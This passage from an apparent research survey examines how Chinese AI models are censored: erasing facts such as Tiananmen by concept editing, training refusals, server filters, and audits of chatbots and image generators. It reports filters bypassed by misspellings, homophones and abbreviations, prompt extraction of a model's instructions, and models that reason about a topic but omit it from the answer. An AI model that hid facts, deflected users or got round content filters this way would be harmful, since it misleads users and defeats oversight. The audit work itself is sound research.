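Only two of the nine combinations produced forgetting that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from real ignorance. One was ROME with "dummy" as the replacement, but the model's overall usefulness fell to 0.15, compared with 0.61 for the model that had never seen the material. The other was IKE with wrong answers as the replacements, which kept usefulness at 0.47. With the longer replacements, ROME damaged the model so badly that it gave no output for many questions. WISE kept the model useful mainly because its edits didn't take effect when the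 model wrote full answers, so the model kept giving the original ones.

IKE's success is of limited use to a censor because the method puts the false answers in the prompt. A hosted service could do this, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model's original knowledge.

### What erasing Tiananmen would take

The killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989 shows how much an edit would have to cover. No experiment described here has tried to remove it, so this is a reconstruction from general history:

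| Association | What the model would have to lose | What the remaining facts would still suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Troops opened fire on the night of 3–4 June 1989 | Beijing had been under martial law since 20 May |
| Place | The army cleared Tiananmen Square and shot people in nearby streets | Students had occupied the square that spring |
| People | Zhao Ziyang, the Party leader, opposed using force | Zhao lost his post that June and spent the rest of his life under house arrest |
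| Consequences | European governments stopped selling arms to China because of the killings | Europe's arms embargo on China dates from June 1989 |
| Images | A man blocked a column of tanks the day after the shootings | A famous photo shows a man facing tanks in Beijing |

Deleting the middle column would still leave a model with enough information to infer that the state used force against a protest movement. Deleting the right-hand column as well would remove parts of the biographies of Chinese leaders and the history of European trade policy.

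A minimum cut would look for something in between. Suppose the target is the statement that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and that the model can reach it in three ways. The numbers are invented and stand for the model's confidence in each fact:

- Hong Kong held a vigil every 4 June (0.9), and the vigil mourned protesters killed in Beijing in 1989 (0.6).
- Europe stopped arms sales to China in June 1989 (0.8), and did so because the army had killed protesters (0.7).
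- Ding Zilin founded the Tiananmen Mothers (0.8), and its members lost relatives when the army opened fire (0.5).

The penalty for removing all six facts is 4.3. Removing only the weaker fact in each pair still breaks all three chains, with a penalty of 1.8. The model could still describe the vigil, the embargo and the group, but not the reasons for them. If asked why Europe stopped selling arms to China, it would have to decline to answer or make up a reason.

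Real events have far more than three chains. Wang and colleagues found 2,618 valid chains in Qwen for their 100 Harry Potter facts, about 26 per fact, and their search still missed some. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024), which treats a whole event as one edit, lists 3,307 questions whose answers should change after 841 events, about four per event. But it built those events from templates, so four is surely too low for a national crisis.

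An editor who replaces the event instead of deleting it must also decide which other historical facts to keep. *EVEDIT* (2024) shows that without this decision, an invented fact can leave a model with contradictory facts. If nothing happened in June 1989, for example, Zhao's fall from power needs another explanation. The edit would also have to work in both Chinese and English, and a chatbot with web search could look the event up unless a filter stopped it.

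### Erasing knowledge or training a refusal

Training a model to refuse avoids most of this work, because the provider only has to recognise questions about the event, not find every fact that implies it. *RULE* (2025) teaches refusal by reinforcement learning and needs both sentences about the topic for the model to complete and direct questions about it. After training, the model also refuses paraphrases and indirect references. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses 100 different refusals, translated into each language it tests, to stop the model from repeating one stock phrase.

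Knowledge usually stays in a language model after an attempt to remove it. One of Hossain and Kagal's comparison models had learned to answer "I don't know". It almost never gave the answers it was meant to forget, but it still assigned them a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.15 in a model that had never seen them. Proud and Fram trained two models that refused all 159 geography questions. When a smaller model supplied a list of possible answers that included the right one, the refusing models chose the right answer 90.8% of the time, close to the unedited model's 96.2%. Some of this accuracy came from the smaller model, since across all 159 questions its own most frequent answer was right about as often as the refusing models' choices.

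Refusals are also easy to undo for anyone who has the weights. In another of Proud and Fram's experiments, all six models trained to refuse had lost most of their refusals by the first check, after eight steps of further training. Other researchers have strengthened or removed political refusals by changing a model's internal activity. Erasure hasn't proved much harder to undo. After Proud and Fram removed a model's ability to program in Perl, training it on eight examples restored at least half of what it had lost.

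Differences in computation don't settle the choice between editing a model and training it to refuse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that erasing one concept from Llama with PISCES takes about a tenth of the computation of RMU, and that further concepts add almost no computation. Their estimate leaves out training the autoencoder, which a provider would need for its own model. Editing was also faster in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024), where removing memorised noise from a very small model took about an hour by fine-tuning on the full data and a minute and a half with the best unlearning method. But that is a different task from teaching refusals, and a company that already runs post-training can add a few thousand refusal examples at little extra cost.

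A provider that has to satisfy Chinese regulators has a more basic reason to prefer refusal, because a substituted answer wouldn't pass the standard's refusal test. Staff can count refusals before filing, but they would struggle to show that a model can't infer a fact. Post-training can also teach the model acceptable answers to the questions it must not refuse. A hosted service therefore has good reason to use refusals and approved answers, and to filter whatever gets through.

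Erasure makes more sense for a provider that plans to publish its model's weights, or one whose government objects to visible refusals. Even then, the provider would have to accept damage to related knowledge and the risk that someone restores the missing facts. It might use erasure for narrow targets, such as the few facts a model has about a little-known dissident, and refusals for subjects as large as Tiananmen.

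## Audits of what chatbots say and withhold

An audit is a systematic test of a finished model by people who did not build it. Audits of political censorship mostly compare how Chinese and foreign chatbots answer the same questions. They are much better at showing what the models withhold or reshape than at showing what caused it, and none has identified a case of concept editing.

### Nine models and 145 questions

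In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu gave four Chinese and five American models 145 requests, such as "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu". They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Most models received each request in 100 separate conversations. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

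| Model | Year tested | Refusals in Chinese | Average length of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 337 characters |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 386–425 |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | 244–251 |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 447 |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–3% | 318–998 |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one, and the difference is large. The difference in answer length is less convincing. Even with refusals excluded, the Chinese models wrote shorter answers on average, but DeepSeek's were about as long as GPT-4's, and ChatGLM's were longer. Much of the gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly twice as much as any other model.

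Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the essential facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek had the highest error rate, about 22%, and Ernie Bot was also clearly worse than the American models. The error rates of BaiChuan and ChatGLM were only two or three percentage points above GPT-3.5's, a difference that could easily be chance. BaiChuan refused more often than any other model but made few extra mistakes when it did answer.

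BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, including the Tiananmen protests, followed by questions about ethnic issues such as Tibet and Xinjiang. It seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders, policies or historical tragedies. The other Chinese models followed a similar order. Some refusals were not obviously political. For example, DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and Pan and Xu suggest that a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason.

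They compared models without observing any company's decisions, and conclude only that Chinese regulation may be an important factor in the gap. The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison is ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM also came from a university, which may have made its developers less cautious.

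### One request in three settings

Models from different countries differ in training data, size and general caution as well as in the laws that apply to them, which is a basic weakness of comparisons between them. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by changing one detail of a request and giving both versions to the same model.

They wrote requests on 18 topics from the point of view of an ordinary citizen who wants help with something lawful and peaceful. Each topic had four versions. The citizen either supported or opposed the government, and wanted either to express an opinion or to organise other people. Each version then appeared in three settings: China, a foreign democracy, and a made-up place with cities such as Kingsport and Fairhaven. Only the city names and the word for the government changed. This gave 18 × 4 × 3 = 216 requests.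 The table shows how often the models refused them in English:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi supplied a practical plan when a user wanted to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but refused and pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same.

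Organising also raised the Chinese models' refusal rates more than criticism did. The models refused 32.6% of requests to express an opinion and 59.7% of requests to organise people, a difference of 27 percentage points. Opposing the government raised refusals by 15 points. The models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people even when the aim was to rally support for the government. When the topic was apolitical, organising raised refusals by only about 8 points. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated complaints but removed posts that could mobilise people.

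The match is imperfect, since the Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues checked whether the models could tell such criticism from mobilisation. Three of the four classified all the requests, and they correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Developers may forbid more than the state requires because a forbidden answer would hurt them more than an unnecessary refusal. Alternatively, general safety training may have made the models refuse more political requests, or the training data may have contained too much state media. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

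American models, which no Chinese regulator oversees, also refused more often when the setting was China. They may have learned that organising there can endanger the user. So a model can treat China differently without any order from Beijing, although the effect was nearly three times as large in the Chinese models.

Liu and colleagues also ran a conventional comparison between countries, with a weak result. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produced a difference at least that large, and leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini eliminated it. An audit with only a few models can reach quite different conclusions depending on which ones it includes.

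### Recent models that answer

Many of the newest Chinese models rarely refuse political questions. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions about China to Chinese, American and other models for Vals AI, an AI evaluation company. GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and said that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented the violations extensively. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but most other recent Chinese models answered, in many cases endorsing the official position.

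This seems to contradict the 86% refusal rate that Liu and colleagues measured a month earlier, and both audits included Qwen3.8 Max. The most likely explanation is that the audits asked for different things, since a model can readily describe protests in China but refuse to help anyone hold one. Ozerov mostly asked for facts and opinions, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity, half of it organising.

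Ozerov scored each answer from −1 to +1 according to how far it leaned towards the Chinese government, and several circumstances changed the result:

- **Language.** Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in Chinese models.
- **Stated place of deployment.** Some models leaned further towards Beijing when their standing instructions placed them at a company in mainland China instead of one in the United States.
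- **Form of the answer.** Requiring a yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially. It also made the models more likely to reason about what a tester expected.
- **Surrounding software.** Chinese models usually refused less and leaned less towards Beijing when they ran inside software for coding agents.

The effect of deployment matters because the weights were the same in each case. The same model can apparently handle political topics in several different ways, depending on clues about its audience. A government tester in Beijing and a journalist in Washington could therefore test the same model and honestly report different results.

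The score measures political lean, which is related to censorship but distinct from it. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if, for instance, it describes the government positively from a "Western liberal-democratic perspective". An accurate favourable answer can therefore raise the score, and a balanced answer scores zero even if it leaves out something important. Readers can choose to count refusals as zero, as +1 or not at all. If refusals count as zero, a model that refused every question would be scored as neutral.

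Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, tested something closer to withholding. They asked models to write social media posts based on 50 harmless political facts and on 50 well-supported claims that the Chinese government dislikes, such as the army's violent suppression of the 1989 protests. The figures show how often each model passed the claim on without weakening it:

| Model | Harmless facts | Claims critical of China |
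|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

In this test, which used only English, GLM again behaved much like a Western model, while DeepSeek and Kimi did not. The harmless facts make it possible to distinguish political filtering from the general wariness of a model such as Claude Opus 5. Part of Kimi's result came from outside the model, because its developer's interface blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China with an error message. For the remaining requests, Quelle and colleagues couldn't tell whether training or a filter was responsible.

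### Filters around the model

Watching the data that a chatbot's server sends can show where censorship happens. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) did this with five chatbots in March 2025. They prepared 80 questions in three written forms, 240 in all, and submitted each one five times. A program typed the questions into the ordinary website while the researchers decrypted the traffic between the browser and the server.

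The researchers found filters at three stages. An input filter checks the question before the model answers. Some services also block the response after a web search, when the server has already sent the links it found. An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can remove text the user has started to read. For example, when they asked Qwen who leads China, its server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the website showed a content warning instead.

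The table shows how many of the 80 questions in each written form a filter blocked at least once:

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

All five companies face the same rules, yet Baidu's filters blocked 13 times as many questions as those of Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance. This is consistent with China leaving each provider to compile its own lists. ByteDance may have relied more on training the model, so the difference in blocking doesn't show that Doubao was 13 times as free.

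Input filters were very consistent. On every service except Baidu-Chat, a question that the input filter stopped once was stopped all five times. Output filters were erratic. Of the 349 questions they blocked at least once, they blocked only 29 in every run, probably because a model words its answer differently each time and only sometimes includes whatever triggers the filter. An auditor who asks each question once could easily miss this.

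The models themselves also refused, but much less often than filters blocked them. Ablove and colleagues noted 57 short refusals from the models, 36 of them from DeepSeek. In the same test, filters blocked DeepSeek in 230 of 1,200 attempts. The researchers were studying filters and looked at the models' own behaviour only in passing, so they may have missed subtler censorship. In one example they did notice, Qwen was asked five times why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post. It once described a "normal cadre rotation", but in the other four runs it reported his dismissal and the rumours of an affair.

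A user often can't tell a filter's refusal from one the model has learned. DeepSeek's input filter produced a polite message with no warning beside it, much like a learned refusal. Doubao's output filter added an apology to the end of a half-written answer, so the refusal appeared to come from the model. The researchers could classify these cases only because they had access to the traffic.

They also got around the filters for every blocked question. They misspelled sensitive words, used Chinese characters with the same sound, or told the model to use abbreviations in its answer. The model then gave a relevant answer that the filter failed to recognise. This is some of the best evidence against erasure in these services, since a model that had lost its knowledge of the subject couldn't have answered. Web search could have supplied some of the facts, but the models gave the same answers when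 the researchers switched it off to avoid the blocks that follow a search.

These results describe 2025, and the services have changed since then. Further tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found no difference in how the filters worked, but people in mainland China may get a different version of the services.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* reports that an earlier study, *R1dacted*, found censorship in the DeepSeek-R1 model itself as well as in the online service. Filters therefore do not fully explain DeepSeek's censorship either.

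### Reasoning that disappears from the answer

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a final answer, and users can read both. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compares the two to look for information that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer.

Researchers collected 646 topics from articles saved by *China Digital Times*, a website that archives censored material. Between February and March 2025, they asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the Suez Canal blockage and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

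Only 12 of the 646 requests (1.9%) produced an error message or an empty reply. In another 72 (about 11%), the model's reasoning contained words from the topic but its final answer contained none. Neither problem occurred with the 20 unrelated topics. The answers that omitted the topic's words were mostly on topics involving criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Rates were highest for law enforcement, politics and history, and the researchers found no cases in science or the environment.

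The 11% figure is a reasonable sign that the model avoided some subjects without openly refusing, but it is a rough measure of how much the model knew about them. The researchers searched for words from their own prompt, and a model can repeat a question in its reasoning without knowing the answer. The final answer might also have discussed the topic in other words, although the examples in the paper are plainly off topic.

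Qiu and colleagues then tried to reconstruct what DeepSeek-R1 would have written if its answer had followed its reasoning. They gave the reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's text with the original answer. Words such as "transparency", "government" and "people" were often missing from the original. So were "dimension", "core" and "objective", which look more like words for planning an answer than words a censor would remove. V3 is also a Chinese model with restrictions, so its text isn't an uncensored standard. This analysis is weaker evidence than the 72 missing topics.

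Neither analysis establishes whether a filter replaced the answer after the model finished reasoning or the model learned in post-training to consider a subject and then avoid it.

### What a refusal count misses

An audit that counts only refusals will miss deflections, which are polite, fluent answers that give little or no help. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers were deflections, compared with 2% in English. A model might, for example, send a would-be organiser to an official complaints office, or qualify its help so heavily that little was left. A keyword search for "sorry" wouldn't find these answers because they don't openly refuse.

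CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) gives more extreme examples. The author asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, most of which had nothing to do with China. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

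On the ten most sensitive topics, material about China replaced a substantial part of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. The topic of a question mattered more than Beijing's relations with the country it concerned. Questions about opposition parties or human rights prompted official wording even for countries in which China has little interest, while questions about food or geography seldom did, except for Taiwan. Counting only refusals would have classified nearly all of these responses as cooperative.

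CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used another AI model, Claude, to score the answers. The requests also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to various hosts, which may add their own instructions. The percentages are therefore best read as results for OpenRouter customers in April 2026, and the same models could behave differently elsewhere.

The language of the prompts can even reverse an audit's conclusion. Willison (2024) reported tests of Qwen 2 in which the model refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English. Some of the Chinese answers were nationalist propaganda, so counting only refusals would make the model look far freer in Chinese than it was. GLM's good results also come mainly from tests in English. On CEIAS's sensitive topics, GLM-5 inserted official Chinese material into 8% of its English answers and 62% of its Mandarin answers.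 In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), an older GLM version answered all 32 political questions accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

Some auditors have looked for an explanation in the models' own output. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) got a model to list the instructions it was following. For a question about China's reputation on human rights, these included avoiding negative or critical language. Such a list is some evidence of a model's instructions, but it is weaker evidence than a leaked company document because a language model can write plausible instructions that nobody gave it.

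### Orders, training data or both

Even a carefully measured gap between Chinese and foreign models doesn't prove that anyone ordered it, because Chinese censors have been deleting material from the web for decades. A model trained on what remains will learn a partial version of events. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call the result "censorship bias".

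State media have a similar effect by adding material. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), the *Nature* study that Osmonbekov described, includes two audits of commercial models. In both, questions in Chinese drew more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same questions in English. The models that did this included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, whose American developers have no obvious reason to favor Beijing in only one language.

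Pan and Xu tried to rule out such explanations in two ways. First, they compared answers in the two languages. They reasoned that if Chinese training text were the whole cause, the models should censor much more in Chinese. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

This is helpful but not decisive, because what a model learns in one language also affects its answers in others. A model that learned about Xinjiang mostly from Chinese newspapers may repeat their account in English. The audits by Ozerov and CEIAS also found bigger differences between languages than Pan and Xu did, although those audits measured slant instead of refusals.

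Second, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, George Orwell's *1984* and the social credit system. The gap in refusals was much smaller on these questions. This makes it unlikely that the Chinese models refused because they were technically inferior or because Chinese customers prefer terse chatbots. It is weaker evidence against training data as the cause, since the more sensitive subjects are the ones that censors have removed from the Chinese web.

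The way a model fails to answer is a better clue to whether the withholding is deliberate. A model trained on little text about a dissident tends to guess wrong. Developers usually use post-training to teach a model to refuse. BaiChuan refuses often and makes few errors, which therefore looks more like deliberate training than ignorance. A filter that removes a finished answer is deliberate almost by definition. Official-sounding answers are the hardest to trace to a cause, because a model could learn them from state newspapers, approved examples in post-training, or both.

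A developer can also deliberately censor a subject without a specific order to do so. A nervous employee may have decided to block Tiananmen, or a stretch of the Great Wall. An audit can show that the answer is missing but can't establish the motive.

### Looking for an edit from outside

Suppose a chatbot claims that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist, as one Chinese model told Pan and Xu. At least five causes could produce that answer or something equally unhelpful:

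| Cause | A sign that would support it | Why the sign isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Service filter | A misspelled name brings back the correct answer | The model may have learned to react to the exact name |
| Post-training | Rewording the question, or changing the language, brings back the correct answer | Many edits also fail when the wording or language changes |
| Gap in the training data | The model knows little about other dissidents either | An edit can damage its knowledge of related people |
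| Ordinary error | The model invents a different biography each time | An edit may suppress the truth without fixing what replaces it |
| Concept edit | The model gives the same false biography every time and knows his associates well | Training on approved answers could have the same effect |

Repeating a question is a simple first step in finding out why a model gives false answers. Pan and Xu asked most models each question 100 times and published their data, so other researchers could check whether the false answers about one person agree. Chance would be a poor explanation if 90 of 100 answers described Liu as a Japanese scientist, but if the answers varied between scientist, footballer and poet, the model probably just lacked information about him.

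A correct answer is more informative than a missing one. If a model describes the Tiananmen killings in response to a misspelled question, with web search switched off, its developer has not thoroughly erased its knowledge of them. The tests by Ablove and colleagues suggest the same for the questions that filters had blocked. They don't rule out a shallow edit that reacts only to certain phrases, or erasure of obscure subjects that weren't among the 80 questions.

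An edit would be most practical on obscure subjects, where an audit is also least likely to find it. An auditor has to know whom to ask about, and will usually choose names from human rights reports or archives of censored articles. A local activist who doesn't appear in those sources won't be in the test. If someone does ask about the activist, a blank or false answer will look like a language model's normal ignorance of a little-known person.

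Comparing two versions of a model would help an auditor. If one release described a dissident accurately and the next gave a false biography while its answers about his colleagues stayed the same, the auditor would have good reason to suspect a targeted change. But developers retrain models between releases, and a few hundred new post-training examples could also have changed that one answer.

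## Audits that use political images

An auditor can ask a model to describe a political picture or to draw one. Description is usually tested on a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text and answers in text, and drawing on an image generator, which turns text into a picture. Nearly all the systematic work on Chinese political subjects has tested description.

### The same model on two hosts

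*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), tested how four Chinese and two American models describe about 200 images. Of these, 160 covered 12 subjects likely to trigger censorship, such as the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and Party leaders, and the rest were controls. The researchers asked each model to describe every image and explain its likely meaning, in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese.

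They ran two of the Chinese models, Qwen and GLM, through more than one hosting company:

| Model | Host | Sensitive images the model described |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | Novita (US) | 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese, 65% in Traditional Chinese |
| Qwen3 VL | Alibaba Cloud International (Singapore) | Under 30% |
| GLM 4.5V | Parasail (US) | Nearly all |
| GLM 4.5V | Z.AI (Singapore) | None of Party leaders or Uyghur protests, and under 30% on five other subjects |
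| Ernie, DeepSeek, GPT-5, Gemini | One host each | Nearly all |

GLM's refusals almost disappeared on the American host, so a filter at Z.AI probably caused them. Z.AI returned blank answers and gave "sensitive" as the reason for stopping. Alibaba's service returned error messages about inappropriate input or output. On the American host, Qwen still refused many requests in Chinese, but it wrote out its refusals instead of returning errors. Ryan and colleagues suggest that these refusals come from the model's weights, which is plausible. Ordinary post-training would explain them better than concept editing, which usually aims to avoid a visible refusal.

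Alibaba's filter was broad enough to block some of the control images. One group of controls mostly showed protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' protest of 2020. Qwen described all the images in this group on the American host but only 85% on Alibaba's service.

When the models did answer, the language of the prompt could change the content. When prompted in English about a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, Ernie mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group, but in Simplified Chinese it warned the user to resist "the infiltration of cults". English prompts didn't always lead to less censorship, though. For a picture of purged officials, Ernie refused to answer in English and gave its least censored answer in Traditional Chinese.

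Omissions were harder to interpret. Only GLM and Gemini named the former president Hu Jintao from his portrait. ChatGPT described him only as a man in formal clothes, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules. Each model was also told its name and developer, which may have made the Chinese models more cautious than they would be in another company's app.

### From refusal to state-aligned framing

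The largest audit of how models describe political images is *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, from August 2026. Its researchers ran nine small open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, on their own settings rather than through the developers' services, and collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every answer, GPT-5.5 relabelled them all, and three human experts checked a sample of 200.

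Chinese prompts produced state-aligned framing in 16.0% of answers, and English prompts in 5.9%. The rate was higher in Chinese for every model, including the two non-Chinese ones. Chinese models used state-aligned framing in 12.9% of their answers, compared with 4.0% for the others, but this difference is less certain than the one between languages. It halved when GPT-5.5 labelled the answers, and with only two non-Chinese models it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both AI judges also missed more than half of the state-aligned answers that the human majority identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

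For 52 subjects, the researchers compared how models responded to a picture of the subject and to the subject's name. For example, they might ask a model to describe a photograph of the Hong Kong activist Agnes Chow, then ask it in text to introduce her. State-aligned framing appeared in 9.8% of responses to pictures and 36.5% of responses to names. The models refused 1.4% of the picture prompts and 25.0% of the name prompts.

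Describing a photograph is a different task from introducing a person, and a model that doesn't recognise Chow has nothing to reframe, so these results don't show that pictures make the models more candid.

The researchers also simplified 14 famous images, for instance by reducing them to outlines or silhouettes. State-aligned framing fell only slightly, from 3.4% for the originals to 2.4% for the silhouettes. It still appeared in 9 of 54 answers about the silhouette of the 1989 hunger strike, but never in answers about silhouettes of a cat and a child. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the models react to a subject they recognise, even when most of the detail is gone.

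About three-quarters of the state-aligned answers replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one or used a euphemism. One answer described the tanks on Chang'an Avenue in 1989 as a "military parade". This resembles concept editing that swaps a target concept for an anchor, though a model could learn the same substitution from state media or post-training. Searching for refusal phrases found only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers.

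Four generations of Alibaba's Qwen show how the balance has changed:

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing | Median answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 characters |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 characters |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 characters |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 characters |

The researchers consider changes in post-training a likely cause, but they can't isolate the effect because the models' size and design also changed. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an official phrase. Qwen3-VL's low refusal rate seems to conflict with ASPI's results, but ASPI tested Alibaba's flagship version, asked what each picture meant, and told the model who had made the picture.

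### Prompts and uploads that generators block

In 2022, the public demo of Baidu's image model ERNIE-ViLG rejected "Tiananmen Square", according to The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI*. MIT Technology Review's *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* describes a wider test, in which the demo blocked Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, "revolution" and "climb walls", a Chinese expression for getting around internet controls. It accepted "democracy" and "government" on their own but rejected "democracy Middle East" and "British government".

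The demo appears to filter words and combinations of words. It also blocked the name of Baidu's founder, Robin Li, which is hard to attribute to the state. The filter stopped these prompts, so the test couldn't show whether the model could draw the square.

A filter can also catch indirect descriptions. Ryan and colleagues report that Baidu's Ernie Bot ended a conversation when asked to draw a "yellow bear in a red shirt", a veiled reference to Xi. Chinese engineers who spoke anonymously to Initium Media compared hunting for such euphemisms to playing Whac-a-Mole.

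Video generators have used similar blocks. Digital Watch's *China’s new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship* reports that Kling, from the Beijing company Kuaishou, returned error messages for "Democracy in China" and "Tiananmen Square protests". Creative Collaboration's *A new Chinese video-generating model appears to be censoring politically sensitive topics* (2024) reports that Kling would animate an uploaded portrait of Xi if the prompt didn't name him. The filter evidently checked only the text. Since the user supplied Xi's face, the result doesn't show that Kling could draw him from his name.

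Sand AI's filter inspected the content of uploaded images. All Global News' *Chinese AI Video Startup Blocks Sensitive Images* reports that the company's website rejected pictures of Xi Jinping, Tank Man, the Taiwanese flag and symbols of the Hong Kong protests, even when the files were renamed. Sand AI had released the model, Magi-1, under an open licence, and TechCrunch's *A Chinese AI video startup appears to be blocking politically sensitive images* attributes the censorship to the hosted version. The open release made little difference to most users, because running Magi-1 well required four to eight high-end graphics processors.

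*T2VSafetyBench* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge how often video models produced the politically sensitive content that prompts were meant to elicit. The rate was 57.7% for Gen-3, an American model; 18.0% for Vidu, 13.7% for Kling and 6.3% for Ying, three hosted Chinese services; and between 26% and 38% for three versions of open-source models. Human reviewers' figures differed from GPT-4's by about five to seven percentage points. A low rate could come from a filter, a cautious model or a weak one, and the paper attributes some of the open models' apparent safety to poor drawing ability.

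The reports of individual tests all describe visible blocks. None describes a generator that silently replaced a political subject with something else, but a journalist looking for error messages could easily miss such a substitution.

### Current image models

No published audit appears to have systematically tested current Chinese image generators on Chinese political subjects. This gap is serious because a named person's face is probably the easiest political concept to erase from an image model.

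The closest substitute is *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, which tested eight downloadable models, including several from Chinese developers. CogView4 produced the intended political figures for 95.0% of prompts, HiDream for 94.5% and DeepSeek's Janus-Pro for 82.6%. These rates are close to those of Western models such as SDXL (92.0%), so these Chinese models don't avoid political figures in general. But the published examples are Trump, Putin and Biden, and a Chinese censor has less reason to remove them than to remove a Chinese dissident. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* also discarded prompts that two leading models failed to draw, which would exclude most obscure people.

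The same benchmark tested erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before any edit, the model drew the political figures for 91.4% of prompts. UCE reduced this to 23.9% and SPEED to 20.1%, and SPEED did much less damage to other pictures. The figures still appeared more often than celebrities did in most of the celebrity tests, partly because a prompt counted as a failure if either of two pictures showed the banned content. These are some of the most direct results on erasing political figures, although the researchers treated the task as a matter of safety.

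Newer image models often have little ability to refuse requests. *AnimalFarm* (2026) tested requests for hateful pictures of animal characters. Qwen-Image, Z-Image-Turbo and Hunyuan Image produced a picture for nearly every prompt, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 did so for 77% of the Chinese prompts and 56% of the English ones. *VMDT* (2025) found that four open-source video models accepted every prompt because they had no built-in refusals or filters.

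Concept editing is more useful for censoring image generators than for censoring chatbots. A chatbot's developer can train it to decline political questions before releasing the weights. If an image model always draws something, its developer would have to leave political material out of the training data or edit it out of the model afterwards, unless they built in some new way to refuse. This is a reason to test image models for such edits, but it isn't evidence that anyone has made them.

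Baidu has also replaced ERNIE-ViLG with a newer model, which the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares with rivals on portraits, complicated instructions and Chinese text. A model that writes Chinese accurately could put a banned slogan on a protest banner, so a political audit should now test written words as well as faces and flags.

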